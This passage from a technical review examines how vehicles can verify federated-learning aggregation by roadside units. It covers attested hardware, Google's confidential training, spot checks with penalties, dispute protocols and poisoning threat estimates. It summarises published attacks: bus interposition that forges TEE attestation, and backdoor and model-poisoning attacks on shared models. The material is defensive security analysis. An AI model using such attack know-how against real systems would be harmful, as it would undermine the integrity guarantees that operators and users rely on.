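Proving that a median was computed correctly takes too much computation to be practical, although an ordinary processor can compute the median of ten updates with a million parameters each in about a second. Attested hardware lets the aggregator run the ordinary program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running in the TEE. A vehicle that trusts both the processor and the program can accept the result without checking the arithmetic.

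Attested hardware works for any aggregation rule a programmer can write, including Krum, reputation scores and nearest-neighbour mixing. It also works for training, where proving a single round could take hours. Google already trains models of up to 10 million parameters inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), for thousands of rounds. Each vehicle only has to check a few signatures and encrypt its update, which software outside the TEE can't read.

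### How a vehicle checks the program

Intel's SGX technology protects part of one application, called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's newer TDX protect an entire virtual machine. In all three, the processor encrypts the protected memory and stops other software from reading or changing it. An RSU with such a processor could run a round like this:

1. The developers publish the source code of the aggregation program and a hash of the finished build. If the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the source and get the same hash.
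2. The RSU loads the program into the protected area, and the processor computes its hash. This is the measurement.
3. The program creates a key pair. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the public key, using a signing key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The vehicle checks the signature and the certificates, then compares the measurement with the published hash.
5. If they match, the vehicle encrypts its update with the public key from the report. Only the program holds the key that decrypts it.
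6. The program combines the updates and signs the new model together with the round number, so the RSU can't substitute another model or last round's result.

If the operator edits the program to ignore one brand of car, the measurement changes and vehicles do not send their updates. The vehicles also need to check the program's settings, because a trimmed mean set to drop no values is a plain mean. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) reports that phones using Meta's system for collecting statistics check the program's hash and start-up parameters, and confirm that the key exchange came from the TEE.

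### Google's system for training on phone data

The best evidence from a system in use is in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Google trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Phones used to compute updates, but now they upload encrypted training data, and all the training takes place in TEEs on Google's servers.

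Google still calls this federated learning, under its 2024 definition based on people's control over their data instead of where training happens. Uploads of text typed on a phone are small, but a car with several cameras would have far more to send and would lose one of the main advantages of sending updates.

A key service, running in a group of TEEs, connects the phones to the servers. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and an access policy. The policy contains the complete Python training program and the hashes of the software that runs it. The phone then encrypts its data with a key tied to that policy. Later, the key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation matches the policy. This root TEE runs the training program and passes some of the work to other TEEs after checking their attestation. Phones therefore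 need to check only the key service's attestation, and they can go offline before training starts, which would also suit a car about to leave an RSU's range.

Outsiders can inspect the system without a participating phone. They can read the programs in the log, rebuild the software from source, and check that the training program provides differential privacy, meaning it adds enough random noise to limit what the model reveals about any one person. While the program is running, Google loads settings and the steps for processing each user's data. Outsiders can't see these, but they can see how the program uses them.

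The new system reached more phones for a Japanese model, collecting 17.8 million uploads in about six days and training on all of them, while the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days. Because the servers have all the uploads at the start, they can also spread each phone's contributions evenly. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each phone contributed at most 3 times, compared with up to 8 in the old system, so the same privacy limit required about half as much noise.

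Daly and colleagues then compared an English model from the new system with the one in production, using groups of 3.5 million phones. People typed just as fast with the new model. It used a third of the privacy budget, so there was a tighter limit on what it could reveal. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The comparison doesn't isolate the overhead of the TEEs, because Google also moved the training from phones to servers.

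Google uses the same infrastructure for statistics. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, describe finding new words that Gboard users type. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, report that a language model inside a TEE sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and that Google's analysts receive only noisy totals.

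### What Google's users still have to trust

Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip manufacturer is independent of Google and doesn't collude with it. The key service can't stop the operator from adding fake uploads. Differential privacy limits what fake uploads can reveal about a real person, but they could still distort a model. No one can verify that old data is deleted either, because the key service depends on a clock the operator controls.

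Encrypted messages can leak information through their length. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from an early version of Google's platform. A message between two servers was 190 bytes long if a user's record belonged to a category already in the batch and 217 bytes if it added a particular new category. An operator could fill the rest of the batch with fake users and learn from the message length which kind of record the real user had sent.

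Google now adds a random amount of padding to these messages. Bell-Clark and colleagues also propose randomising when the program requests more memory, since memory use can reveal similar information. They leave message timing and memory access patterns as open problems. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (May 2026), Gascón and Raykova announced a system that combines TEEs with cryptographic secure aggregation, so it doesn't rely on hardware alone to hide individual contributions.

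Google designed the system mainly to protect people's data from the operator, not to prove to phones that they received the right model. The root TEE gives the operator the finished model unencrypted. A vehicle network would also need the signature in step 6 above, because otherwise an RSU could run the correct program and then distribute a different model.

### An honest program with chosen inputs

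A TEE protects a program while it runs, but the machine's owner still controls the network connection and the disk. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests in which the owner used this control to damage the model, even though the attested program ran correctly. In one, the owner let only 20 participants' updates through in each round instead of 50, which reduced accuracy on colour photographs from 86.6% to 72%. In the other, the owner blocked participants whose data included trucks, and the model recognised only 12.5% of truck images instead of 84%.

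The owner can also stop the program and restart it from an old saved state. This is especially harmful with Krum, which returns a single participant's update. The owner can rerun the round without that update to get another participant's, and repeat this to collect many individual updates that the TEE was supposed to hide.

Google's key service prevents such reruns by recording how far each program has progressed. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and fails during round 206. It can restart from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the round-200 model again with different noise.

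DIST-FL uses several TEE servers to prevent both kinds of attack. One server leads each round and lists the updates it has received. The others send it any that are missing, and the leader can't start until enough servers have replied. The servers also record each result in a shared ledger that rejects old states. Neighbouring RSUs could do this if each vehicle's message reached more than one of them.

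On 50 cloud machines in three cities, DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, compared with 1,210 seconds for a single TEE. A system that instead used cryptography to split the aggregation among three parties had reached only 39% after 2,097 seconds. These results support the claim that TEEs are much faster than cryptography, but the tests didn't include an unprotected server, so they don't measure how much TEEs slow training.

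### Doing most of the work outside the protected area

Early enclaves had little memory. The older version of SGX could protect 512 megabytes, but updates of 1.3 million parameters each from 100 vehicles take up about 520 megabytes. *OPSA* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies limited memory as the main bottleneck in SEAR, an earlier system that aggregates entirely inside a TEE.

OPSA combines a TEE with masking. Participants send masked updates, and the TEE handles the shared keys needed to remove the masks. This should allow the server to do the heavy additions in ordinary memory. Participants send only one message per round, whereas comparable protocols without a TEE need at least three exchanges. Guan and colleagues report that OPSA is 2 to 10 times faster than the best earlier schemes over many rounds. Attestation doesn't cover additions performed outside the TEE, so OPSA has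 a separate module for verifying the result. Zhou compared the linear-tag scheme with this module.

*Secure and Verifiable Edge-Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes a design for drones that also divides the work. Each drone encrypts its update in a form that allows addition, then signs the encrypted version. The enclave checks all the signatures in one calculation. If the check fails, it repeatedly splits the batch in half until it finds the corrupted updates. In tests with handwritten digits, accuracy was about 3% higher than with two schemes that check only a sample of each update, and the design needed about 20% less computation.

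These results provide little information about the enclave's overhead, because the paper doesn't compare the design with an unprotected server. The listed server processor, a Xeon Gold 6226R, also predates SGX support in that product line, so the enclave probably ran as a software simulation.

The protocol has a more serious gap. The paper's introduction places aggregation inside the enclave, but in the detailed steps the unprotected part of the server adds up the encrypted updates and sends the new model to the drones. The enclave then checks only that all the drones received the same model. A dishonest server could leave out an update, or send every drone the same wrong model, and still pass this check.

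### Opening the cabinet

Roadside units (RSUs) are often in unattended cabinets beside public roads, and vehicles may not trust the operator. Current server trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect against malicious software but not against someone who can attach a device to the circuit board.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that hobbyists could build a device for under $1,000 that reads the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. The encryption in these processors is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. By watching this traffic, the researchers recovered a secret key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false attestation reports for programs running without any protection. The attack also recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

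In a road network, opening one cabinet could therefore affect many junctions. An attacker who extracted the attestation key could set up any number of false aggregators on ordinary computers, and vehicles would accept their attestation.

The weakness results partly from giving TEEs more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to weaker memory encryption when it increased protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The newer processors relieve the memory shortage that OPSA was designed to work around, but they are easier to attack physically.

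In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented another attack, using a small purpose-built device that takes minutes to install and makes the processor read old data as if it were new. The device interfered with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel TDX the researchers could forge attestation reports.

Intel and AMD had already excluded physical attacks from what their products protect against. Intel maintains that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and the researchers report that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. AMD also plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). After an earlier attack, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, SecurityWeek reported. AMD has sometimes released updates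 for flaws it considers out of scope, including one in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that requires physical access.

Amir (2026) writes in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is also adding tamper resistance to some chips, apparently including its Versal programmable chips. Protection inside a chip would not necessarily stop a device attached between the processor and its memory.

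An operator may be able to attack the machine without physically tampering with it. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, and vehicles can reject machines whose reports show outdated firmware. The physical attacks are harder to deal with because they worked on fully updated machines.

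Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain operators are responding by accepting only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Attestation alone can't confirm a machine's location. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attackers could redirect a connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

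A list of approved processors would stop machines that aren't on it from using a stolen key, but it can't make a roadside cabinet secure. It would be safer to put the TEE in a guarded data centre and have RSUs forward encrypted updates to it. An RSU could then drop or delay updates but couldn't read them, or alter them undetected. But the system would lose the benefit of averaging near the vehicles, because every update would travel over the slower connection to the data centre.

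### Whether roadside units support attestation

Most roadside units probably don't support this kind of attestation. They are usually compact, low-power computers, while SEV-SNP and TDX are features of server processors. The Intel servers that Chuang and colleagues studied need at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX to work. A city could install such a server at a major junction, but it would need much more space, power and cooling than a standard unit.

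Many small Arm processors have a protected mode called TrustZone, which separates sensitive code from other software. TrustZone alone doesn't give a distant vehicle a signed report from the manufacturer, so the maker of the roadside unit would have to add that. Some devices have a security chip that can sign a record of the software loaded at start-up. This record can reveal a modified program, but the chip doesn't encrypt the memory while the program runs.

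*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) explains that Google attests its servers but not people's devices because TEEs aren't widely available on them. Vehicles are likely to have the same limitation, so an attested aggregator can show how it combined the updates but not whether each vehicle trained honestly.

Support is also changing on servers. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX after a coming generation of Xeon processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. DIST-FL and the drone design both use SGX, so they would eventually need adapting to protected virtual machines.

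## The case for random checks backed by penalties

Most roadside units can't attest to the software they run, and proving a single round of training could take hours. Random checks avoid both problems by leaving most results unchecked. An operator whose node cheats to save computing time risks a penalty, and if the penalty is large enough, the operator is better off having the node do the work honestly. Because only a few results need checking, each check can be thorough and use a lot of computation.

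*Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012) analyzed a system of random checks and fines for two hired database servers. The owner sends each query to one server, or with a small probability α to both, and fines them if their answers differ. With suitable fines, neither server gains by cheating, and the owner pays for only 1 + α computations per query on average. *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (2021) applied similar reasoning to devices that train models. Each device posts a deposit and loses it if a test finds a faked computation.

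### How often to check and how much to fine

Suppose that a check falls on any given result with probability p, that checks are independent, and that a check always recognises cheating. A node that cheats in R rounds escapes every check with probability (1 − p)^R, so the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − p)^R

| Rounds of cheating | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
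| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | 99.997% |

Let g be the gain from cheating in one round and F the penalty. Cheating earns g − pF per round on average, which is a loss whenever F > g/p. At p = 5%, the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain. The number of rounds doesn't matter as long as the first failed check ends the cheating, because each further round offers the same gain at the same risk.

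Deterring a node that keeps cheating after a failed check takes a larger deposit if the node can lose it only once. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a participant that skips 100 of 1,000 rounds and keeps all the savings. At p = 5%, the paper sets the deposit at 1.12 times the total saving, or 112 times the saving per round. At p = 1%, the deposit rises to 1.76 times the total. Both figures include a 10% safety margin and allow for a 1% chance of punishing an honest participant.

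Mistaken fines on honest nodes raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty must exceed g/(d − e), where g is the gain from cheating, d is the chance that a cheater is fined, and e is the chance that an honest node is fined. If d is 5% and e is 1%, the minimum is 25g. An honest node then loses an average of a quarter of g per result to mistaken fines, and it will leave unless its pay covers this loss. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) defines an upper limit on penalties, beyond which participants give up even cooperation that would benefit everyone.

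Random checks are much better at deterring laziness than sabotage. Penalties work as intended only if whoever profits from cheating also pays them, and an intruder who takes over an honest operator's RSU risks the operator's deposit. A rival may also value ruining the model far more than saving a few seconds of computing time, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that such benefits are hard to quantify. At a 5% check rate, a saboteur who needs only one bad round has a 95% chance of escaping a check.

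### Spot checks in Nautilus

Nautilus, by Wu and colleagues, applies spot checks to vehicles. One round works like this:

1. The RSU sorts the vehicles into nine tiers by computing power and bandwidth. It then sets how many passes each vehicle makes over its data, what share of its update's entries it sends, and how many bits it uses for each entry.
2. The RSU posts a hash of this schedule on a blockchain, then sends the schedule out.
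3. Each vehicle trains, compresses its update and sends it to the RSU. A digest of the update and the settings the vehicle says it used go on the blockchain.
4. The blockchain's nodes compare these settings with the schedule and provisionally accept the updates that match.
5. The system picks 5% of the updates at random. The vehicles that sent them must produce a zero-knowledge proof that they followed the schedule. If a proof is missing or invalid, the system discards the update and lowers the vehicle's reputation, and in severe cases it excludes the vehicle.

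The proof has fewer than 10,000 constraints. Wu and colleagues report that a mid-range vehicle chip can produce the proof in 3 to 5 seconds and that checking it takes about 2 milliseconds.

The experiments compared Nautilus with plain federated averaging and with zkFL, which generates a proof for every round. Each method trained an image classifier on simulated vehicles with different amounts of data, bandwidth and computing power.

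| | Time, 10 vehicles | Time, 30 vehicles | Time, 50 vehicles | Accuracy, 50 vehicles | Data sent, 50 vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 1,624 s | 2,896 s | 4,682 s | 80.5% | 68.1 GB |
| zkFL | 1,917 s | 3,533 s | 5,853 s | 80.4% | 68.2 GB |
| Nautilus | 985 s | 1,354 s | 1,876 s | 79.1% | 11.4 GB |

Nautilus took 68% less time than zkFL, mainly because of its scheduling and compression. Spot checks account for only a small part of the difference. With 50 vehicles, zkFL took 25% longer than plain averaging, so dropping its proofs would save about a fifth of its time.

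In a test with ten vehicles, the blockchain steps took 158 milliseconds of a 9.9-second round, or 1.6%. Wu and colleagues timed only local training and communication besides these steps, so the figure seems to leave out the time vehicles spend producing proofs. If each vehicle has a 5% chance of being checked in a round, about 40% of rounds with ten vehicles include at least one check. Producing a proof would lengthen such a round by 30% to 50%, unless the vehicle could work on it during the next round.

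### What a Nautilus check can catch

The 99.4% detection rate applies to a vehicle that cheats in 100 rounds. A vehicle that cheats in three rounds and then leaves has only a 14% chance of being checked. Wu and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated trials, and the results were within 0.2 percentage points of the formula. This confirms the arithmetic, but the simulation apparently counts every check on a cheating vehicle as a detection, so it doesn't test whether the proof would expose the cheating.

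Another of their tests had 5 cheaters among 50 vehicles, each cheating in every third round, and gave a detection rate of 99.98%. That number matches the chance of catching at least one of the five over 100 rounds. The chance of catching any particular cheater over those rounds is about 83%.

A bigger problem is that the proof does not cover the training calculations. To keep the proof small, Wu and colleagues include only a counter of training passes, a hash of the entries sent and the number of bits per entry. A vehicle could apparently set the counter to five without training at all, fill its update with random numbers, compress it as instructed and pass the check.

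If a check detects cheating with probability q, the overall chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^R and the penalty must exceed g/(pq). The value of q may be close to 1 for a vehicle that compresses its update incorrectly, but close to 0 for one that fakes its training, in which case more frequent checks don't help.

It's also unclear whether the penalties are large enough. A lower reputation matters only to a vehicle that expects to return under the same identity. Wu and colleagues mention deducting pledges as a possible penalty but don't give an amount.

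### Repeating the training without seeing the data

Repeating a vehicle's training would catch faked work, but the checker would normally need the vehicle's data. Su and colleagues avoid this with secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate jointly on pieces of data that reveal nothing on their own. A participant commits to its training data before training starts and to its gradient after each round. The system chooses which gradients to audit only after these commitments. For an audited gradient, the participant splits the relevant data among a committee of verifiers, who repeat the step and compare the results.

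In tests where every gradient was audited, this method rejected all the stale, reversed and amplified gradients and accepted all the honest ones. For five participants training a network of about 62,000 parameters over 1,000 rounds, repeating all the training would take an estimated 1,920 seconds, auditing 1% of it 19.5 seconds, and zero-knowledge proofs about 12,190 seconds. These times exclude communication, and the figure for proofs comes from different hardware.

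Each participant in this test took only one training step per round, on one example. In federated averaging, a vehicle might take 250 steps per round. If it faked 50 of them and the audit repeated one at random, q would be 0.2. At a 5% audit rate, the penalty would have to exceed 100 times the gain. The verifiers must also follow the protocol, and most of them must be honest. As with proofs of training, correct training on mislabelled data still passes the audit.

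### Does anyone check the roadside unit's sum?

The Nautilus threat model includes RSUs that discard updates or favour certain vehicles. However, Wu and colleagues apply spot checks only to vehicles and describe no step that compares the new model with the updates used to produce it. An RSU could leave out an update, change the weights or publish an invented average without failing a check. It could also commit to an unfair schedule, since the hash only prevents it from changing the schedule later.

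A random check of the sum would be easy to add because the digests already record which updates the vehicles submitted. For 5% of rounds, an auditor could obtain the updates, compare them with the digests and recompute the average in a fraction of a second. The drawback is that the auditor would see the individual updates.

*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) proposes a system that does cover the aggregator. Participants pay a deposit to reserve a place in the round, publish an identifier for their update and later claim a refund or reward. The coordinator publishes each new model and closes the round by fixed rules. Others can replay its recorded decisions and hold the coordinator responsible for errors. In a test with 200 participants and 12 rounds, the system made 5,026 blockchain transactions and used 829.7 million gas (Ethereum's unit for charging for computation), or about 346,000 per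 update. Most of the gas was used to reserve places and publish identifiers.

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) combines penalties with proofs that the sum is correct. An invalid proof costs the offender 30% of its stake. Favouring some contributors when removing masks costs 20%, and failing to complete a round costs 10%.

### Planting a temporary pattern in an update

In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, Qin and colleagues adapt a method of attack, the backdoor, to let participants check the aggregator. A backdoor is a hidden response trained into a model, such as labelling any image with a certain mark as a bird. If a participant plants a backdoor in its own update and the new model shows that response, the aggregator must have included the update.

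1. One participant acts as the verifier in each round. A secret number that each participant receives at the start determines its turn, so the server doesn't know who the verifier is.
2. The verifier stamps a patch of 2 × 2 pixels on some of its own images and gives them all the same false label, such as "bird".
3. It computes the gradient that would teach the model this response, multiplies it by 10 and adds it to its normal update.
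4. When the new model arrives, the verifier runs it on the stamped images. If the model labels at least 70% of them as birds, the verifier accepts the round.

When the server left out the verifier's update, the share dropped to about 10%, the same as guessing. Ordinary training soon erases the pattern because neural networks tend to forget what later training doesn't reinforce. Participants also fine-tune the final model on clean data.

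If the server omits a fraction ρ of the participants in each of k rounds, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k. For ρ = 10%, this is 65% after ten rounds and over 99.99% after a hundred. The formula holds only if the verifier's turn stays secret, but the turns repeat in the same order, and each verifier broadcasts its verdict. If the broadcast reveals who sent it, the server knows the whole order after one cycle and can omit anyone who isn't verifying that round without being caught. Drawing a new order for each cycle would prevent this.

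The method is fast. For ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, Qin and colleagues measured 1.03 seconds of extra work per round, compared with 1,934 seconds for LightVeriFL's homomorphic hashes. The gap would be smaller for the fastest tag schemes. Scaled in proportion to network size, Zhou's linear tags would take about 10 seconds, although on a different machine. Tags can also detect any change to the sum, while the backdoor test mainly shows whether the server included the verifier's update. A server that includes the update and then adds a small error would probably pass.

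Screening with a coordinate-wise median or Krum would probably remove the planted pattern, because the verifier's update contains a signal amplified tenfold and trained on false labels, which makes it look like an attack. The verifier would then accuse an honest server of dropping its update. Averaging over n participants also divides the signal by n, so larger groups need stronger amplification. The tests used no screening, and Qin and colleagues designed the method for secure aggregation, where the server can't screen individual updates. Without screening, however, an attacker's backdoor amplified in the same way would get into the average as easily as the verifier's signal.

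### Giving the same job to several nodes

If several nodes do the same work, a mismatch means at least one result is wrong. Tahera and colleagues' committee of RSUs already works this way when each member averages the same updates. But repeating training requires giving every extra node a copy of the data, so it is mainly an option when vehicles already hand their training to RSUs.

Matching answers can still be wrong. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) gives the example of two nodes that look for objects in images. Both can save effort by always answering that there is no object. Their answers match, so neither pays a fine, and neither gains by being the only one to work honestly. A bounty for an honest node whose partner cheats removes the incentive to cheat together, and deposits ensure that cheaters can pay their fines.

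A majority vote needs 2s + 1 copies to outvote s dishonest nodes. If the node that assigned the work can recompute a few disputed pieces, s + 1 copies are enough, because at least one comes from an honest node and recomputing shows which. For three dishonest nodes, this means four copies instead of seven. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (2024) describes such a scheme for distributed training. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (2024) extends the approach to other ways of dividing the data, using comparisons between groups of workers to find the dishonest ones.

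*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) covers the case where most nodes are dishonest but earn money only if their answers are accepted. The collector accepts the answers if the highest and lowest are close enough, and uses the midpoint, so a dishonest node has a reason not to stray too far from the others. In one example with a single honest node, the collector accepted 81% of rounds at its best threshold. The typical error was about three times the largest error an honest node could make, which would be too much for many uses.

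### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

When two nodes disagree about a long computation, a referee can settle the dispute by repeating only the first step where their results differ. Suppose the job is to start with 1, add 1, multiply by 3, subtract 1 and double the result. One node reports the intermediate values 2, 6, 5 and 10, and the other reports 2, 6, 7 and 14. They agree up to 6 and disagree on the next value, so the referee only has to compute 6 − 1 to see that the second node is wrong. In practice the nodes commit to hashes of their intermediate values in advance, which prevents them from changing those values during the dispute.

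*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies this to training. The nodes first compare hashes of the model at regular checkpoints, then repeat the disputed stretch with closer checkpoints until they find the first training step on which they differ. Within that step they find the first operation that differs, such as one matrix multiplication, and the referee computes only that. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the nodes repeat less than 6% of the training. The referee gets the correct result if at least one node is honest, but will accept a wrong answer if they all cheat.

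A dispute procedure can also check whether a node screened an update correctly. In *PoCQ* (2026), a system for training without a central server, validators reject updates that point in an unusual direction. A rejected participant can challenge the decision, and the validator must then reveal its own update and those it used for comparison so that others can repeat the calculation. Participants lose reputation if their challenge fails, which discourages frivolous challenges. But only rejected participants can bring a challenge, so no one can challenge a validator for wrongly accepting a harmful update.

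### When honest devices disagree

Dispute protocols compare hashes, and even a tiny difference between two results produces completely different hashes. Honest devices often get slightly different results because computers round after each addition, which makes the total depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down to 100. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding this to 100 gives 101. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different GPUs split up the same calculation differently, so they add in different orders. The differences between the models grow over many training steps.

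This need not affect disputes over an RSU's sum. If vehicles round their updates to whole numbers, as tag schemes already require, the total is the same in any order. For training, there are three main remedies:

- **Fix the order of operations.** Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that gives identical results on different GPUs. It increased training time by 67% for a language model with a billion parameters on one GPU, but by 312% for one with 66 million. Small models suffer more because they make less use of the GPU's parallel processors, which is bad news for the modest models that vehicles are likely to train. *EigenAI* (2026) also relies on identical results, but for running models instead of training them.
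- **Record the rounding.** Srivastava and colleagues train with extra precision, round at regular points and log the direction of rounding in close cases. An auditor who follows the log gets exactly the same model. This worked across three types of Nvidia GPU for networks of 23 million and 117 million parameters.
- **Allow a tolerance.** Yao and colleagues measure how much honest GPUs differ on each operation and accept results within that range. None of their attacks on four models succeeded within these measured limits. When they used theoretical worst-case limits instead, up to 2.4% of attacks on a language model succeeded.

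Su and colleagues also use a measured tolerance for their private audits, but it depends heavily on calibration. They rejected no honest work after calibrating on 100 honest training steps, but after calibrating on only 20, they rejected 32% of honest steps when the inputs were longer than those used for calibration.

### How long to wait for a challenge

Dispute protocols work only if someone starts a dispute. Challengers must pay to repeat the work and lose that money if they find no error, so few will do it if cheating is rare. Yao and colleagues therefore combine voluntary challenges with random audits funded by user fees.

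Challengers also need time. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues note that systems of this kind often leave results open to challenge for several days, in case a congested network or a hostile node delays an honest challenger. In *SettleFL*, Liang, Hua and colleagues (2026) recommend using an immediate proof to settle payments to participants only when waiting would cost more than producing and checking the proof.

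A payment can usually wait for a one-day challenge period to end, but the next training round needs a model immediately. With rounds as short as those in the ten-vehicle Nautilus test, vehicles would train on a false average about 8,700 times before the period ended.

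## Disagreement over who may be dishonest and whether they collude

A long challenge period is worthwhile only if some node is likely to cheat. Researchers disagree about which node that is, and each of the five approaches guards against a different adversary.

| Approach | Assumed adversary | Excluded case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical screening | A minority of participants that send harmful updates | A dishonest aggregator, or a dishonest majority |
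| Tags on the sum | An aggregator that returns a wrong total | Participants that help the aggregator, or send harmful updates |
| Cryptographic proofs | Whoever runs the computation | A correct computation on false data |
| Attested hardware | The machine's operator and its other software | Someone who attacks the circuit board, or a dishonest chip maker |
| Spot checks with penalties | A node that cheats when it pays to | A saboteur, or an intruder who risks someone else's deposit |

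*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) checks the server's sum but assumes that participants follow the protocol, leaving harmful updates to other work as a separate problem. Some schemes for vehicles focus on dishonest vehicles. For example, the scheme by Li Yahong and colleagues uses a group key and cosine similarity to trace and expel them.

### How common poisoning is likely to be

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that research had greatly exaggerated the threat from participants. Many attack papers assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of participants. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

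The paper, which has two co-authors from Google, proposes much lower limits. An attacker who only alters the training data on devices might reach 0.1% of participants. One who breaks into devices and writes the updates directly (model poisoning) might reach 0.01%. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a botnet or compromise a popular app, then keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone able to do this could make money more easily from bank fraud or ransomware.

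The researchers simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, of whom 25 to 50 took part in each round. With plain averaging, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of participants | Model poisoning, 0.01% of participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Colour photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

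The last column doesn't support Shejwalkar and colleagues' description of plain averaging as highly robust. Model poisoning lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 points on two of the three datasets, and elsewhere in the paper they call a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a real service. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, attacks by 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. One of the rules that require the least computation, which shortens any update longer than a fixed limit, protected the model about as well as the sophisticated ones.

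They consider the threat even smaller when up to a hundred organisations train a model together, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. A group of carmakers would fit this description, but their individual cars would not.

Later researchers largely agree that idealised tests overstate the risk. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks with 100 participants, 1% to 10% of whom were malicious. The server picked 10 participants at random in each round, and participants differed in data, computing power and connection quality. On a table of hospital records, one attack was consistently effective while three others did poorly. On photographs and text, several attacks still worked well. The paper reports no results for attacks that simply lower accuracy, the kind Shejwalkar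 and colleagues studied, so it supports their general argument without retesting their figures.

Random selection provides part of the protection. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 participants to have at least four selected in nearly every round. They also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular participant five times in a row. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 has at least one selected in a given round about 67% of the time, and in five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

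*XFED* (2026) disputes the low estimates, arguing that silently spreading malware could plausibly reach a significant share of participants and citing real cases of such malware. It also proposes an attack in which compromised devices never communicate with one another, so the attacker doesn't have to coordinate them in every round. Neither point shows how many devices in a real training system are compromised.

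The estimates for phones don't apply directly to vehicles. If a roadside unit (RSU) averages updates from ten vehicles, one compromised vehicle makes up 10% of the group, a thousand times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. An attacker can also park beside an RSU and join every round, so participation isn't random. But a car costs far more than a $25 phone, so buying a fleet of cars for an attack is unrealistic. The more serious risk is probably a software flaw that affects every car of one model.

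Shejwalkar and colleagues add that an attacker who controls at least 10% of participants is most plausibly an insider at the app's developer, who could probably control the server as well. A company that writes the software for a carmaker's vehicles and also runs its aggregator could be in the same position. When one party controls both the participants and the server, a scheme that distrusts only one of them offers little protection.

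### No public record of a cheating aggregator

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an aggregator in a deployed federated-learning system returning a false result. Papers on verification argue from motive instead. *VCD-FL* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes two possibilities, a lazy server that skips some of the work and a server that works with corrupt participants to get a false result accepted, but it cites no incident of either.

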